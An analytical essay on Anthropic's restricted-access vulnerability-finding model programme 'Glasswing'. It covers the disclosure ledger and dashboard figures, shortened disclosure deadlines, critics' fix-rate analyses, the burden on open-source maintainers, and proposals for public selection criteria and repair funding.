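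Public reports can help intruders. The ledger is a good answer to this problem because it lets Anthropic commit to a claim before it can safely publish the details. But a hash cannot show that a finding is real, and Anthropic decides when to update the record. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the first update came more than three months after the ledger launched.

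Anthropic also decides how long maintainers have to fix a flaw before it publishes the flaw. It used to allow 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic says it will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

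Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: AI can now help write fixes, and if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects anyone. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, will also cut its deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The reasoning is sound, but two private companies are setting the repair schedule for software that neither of them owns.

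### Similar models reach the public

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such a model within 6 to 12 months. Axios had already reported in May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's model at finding flaws and writing exploits.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Work on the safeguards may have gone faster than expected, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's judgement that they were now strong enough.

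By October, the safeguards on Anthropic's public models blocked most cybersecurity work, including much of what defenders do. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions, as described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Existing Glasswing members moved into one of these levels. In return for fewer filters, users accept closer monitoring, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) points out. An open application process is fairer than an invitation, though the company still decides who gets access.

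### Was the model as capable as Anthropic said?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat such announcements sceptically, as advertising. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, examines the public evidence and considers finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

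Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because the tests were too easy to show a difference.

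The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on that scale. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

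Anthropic therefore has stronger evidence for caution than for its claim that the model is uniquely valuable to defenders. The skill that had clearly improved sharply was the one attackers need most. Organisations without access could already use older models to find many flaws, so exclusion harmed them less than the launch announcement implied.

### What the ledger's numbers mean

On 2 November Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard that accompanies its ledger. It covers only the open-source work.

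| Stage | Number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 | Most still await human review |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Whether unreviewed candidates are as reliable |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Some were already known, or may not be worth fixing |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 went directly, without the outside firms' check |
| Patched | 629 | Users may not have installed the fix |

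A week later Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, published a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

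The German site KIberblick compared the review with the dashboard in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). It found that Garrity's figures were accurate but that some of the conclusions were not. Anthropic knows of 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. (Neither critic is disinterested, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and KIberblick runs its own AI search for them.)

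The fix rate is about 12 per cent, based on 629 patches for 5,087 reports. This is a fairer measure than dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates, which gives less than 1 per cent, because nobody can fix a flaw they have not heard about. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent. The rate then doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

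Garrity also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects untidy records. VulnCheck provided better evidence that others sometimes fixed flaws first when, in June, it identified several ledger entries where the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report.

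None of these counts measures safety directly. Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt the danger, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time. The flaws also differ greatly in importance. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

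The ledger's largest omission is the partners' own work. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Because the ledger leaves out such repairs, it may well cover the least successful part of the project. Outsiders have no comparable record of how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remain unfixed.

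### Protection stalls at the repair stage

A repaired flaw in shared software is close to a pure public good. For example, Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

Only the chosen organisations can use the model, so how widely its benefits spread depends on how they use it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who uses the browser benefits. When the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, the bank and its customer benefited, but the fraudster could still try a bank without access to the model. The case for early access is therefore much stronger for software suppliers than for companies that will mainly protect themselves.

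Even in shared software, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms it, writes a fix and gets users to install it. A repair resembles a weakest-link good because its slowest stage limits the whole process. The slow stages are now the ones that people carry out. Anthropic's May update reports that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Business customers using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because, according to Anthropic, they did not have to go through volunteers.

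If the volunteers behind a program can fix 10 serious flaws a month and receive 15 reports, five flaws a month go unrepaired. If a better model doubles the reports to 30, 20 go unrepaired. With a 30-day deadline, those 20 become public before anyone has a fix, and the program's users may be worse off than if nobody had looked. Paying someone to fix another 20 a month would do more good than any improvement in the model. Anthropic's practice of agreeing on a pace reduces this danger, but it does not bind other companies that send reports.

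In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends the results directly to maintainers who sign up, without human review. The service was an attempt to get around Anthropic's shortage of reviewers. The company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

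Skipping outside review speeds up reporting but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project had published 34 such reports by early November. Its maintainers rejected 19 of them, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real covers only findings that the outside firms had reviewed. Garrity thinks the curl results cast doubt on that claim, but because the curl reports had not been reviewed, the comparison is better evidence of how much work the reviewers save maintainers.

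Announcing further support for defenders that month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### The case for leaving the choice to Anthropic

The best argument for private control is that a company can act faster than a government. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it. A government that had to write criteria, invite applications and hear appeals might have taken a year, and by then other companies would have had similar models.

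Secrecy also matters, because until a maintainer ships a fix, every additional person who knows about a flaw could leak it. A government may also have mixed motives, because its intelligence agencies can use unrepaired flaws to spy on other countries. Maintainers might reasonably prefer to get reports from a company that has no such use for the flaws.

Each organisation with access is also another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model, and Anthropic is well placed to monitor how people use it. No outside body forced the company to be cautious. It passed up sales, at least for a time, and paid for work on programs whose users will never be its customers. This counts somewhat against the prediction that companies will spend little to protect outsiders, although Anthropic also gained publicity and an introduction to many large customers.

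These arguments are strongest for the first weeks, when Anthropic had to pick a first group quickly and quietly. They don't justify still keeping its reasons for individual choices private months later. Some security specialists also thought the urgency was exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that the model was "a real technical advance" but that what people knew about its likely effects did not warrant the response.

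### What public conditions could add

Publishing selection criteria would be the easiest condition to meet. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* already lists criteria such as how many other projects depend on the software, how exposed it is to remote attack and how critical it is to security. Similar criteria for the most capable models would let a water company see why it was rejected, without revealing anything about software flaws. Anthropic could also publish the number of applicants it turned down in each industry and country.

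An outside reviewer could check what the ledger omits, including how many of the partners' flaws remain open, whether Anthropic favours its business partners, and why the company has confirmed about 6,000 flaws but reported fewer than 1,900 of them after review. Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed many reports, and some of the flaws were already known. METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way, with access that Anthropic controlled. Garrity's review shows that an uninvited critic with public data can raise the right questions but can also misread a column.

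The official proposals mostly concern restricting access to models. The White House was considering rules on release, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could limit a dangerous model to certain customers. Neither would help a hospital supplier that Anthropic had turned down. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Six months later, it moved Glasswing's members into its own access programme. An independent body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals, while Anthropic kept the power to cut off a user who misused the model.

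Criteria and reviews would make access fairer, but they would not get software repaired. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, and Anthropic has since offered maintainers free tools and worked with a foundation that helps them sort reports. But someone still has to read each report, decide whether the patch is safe and release it. Companies that build products on open-source code benefit from that work whether or not they pay for it, so they have a reason to let others pay. Governments could fund maintainers directly, or require any developer that sends AI-generated reports in bulk to pay towards the repairs.
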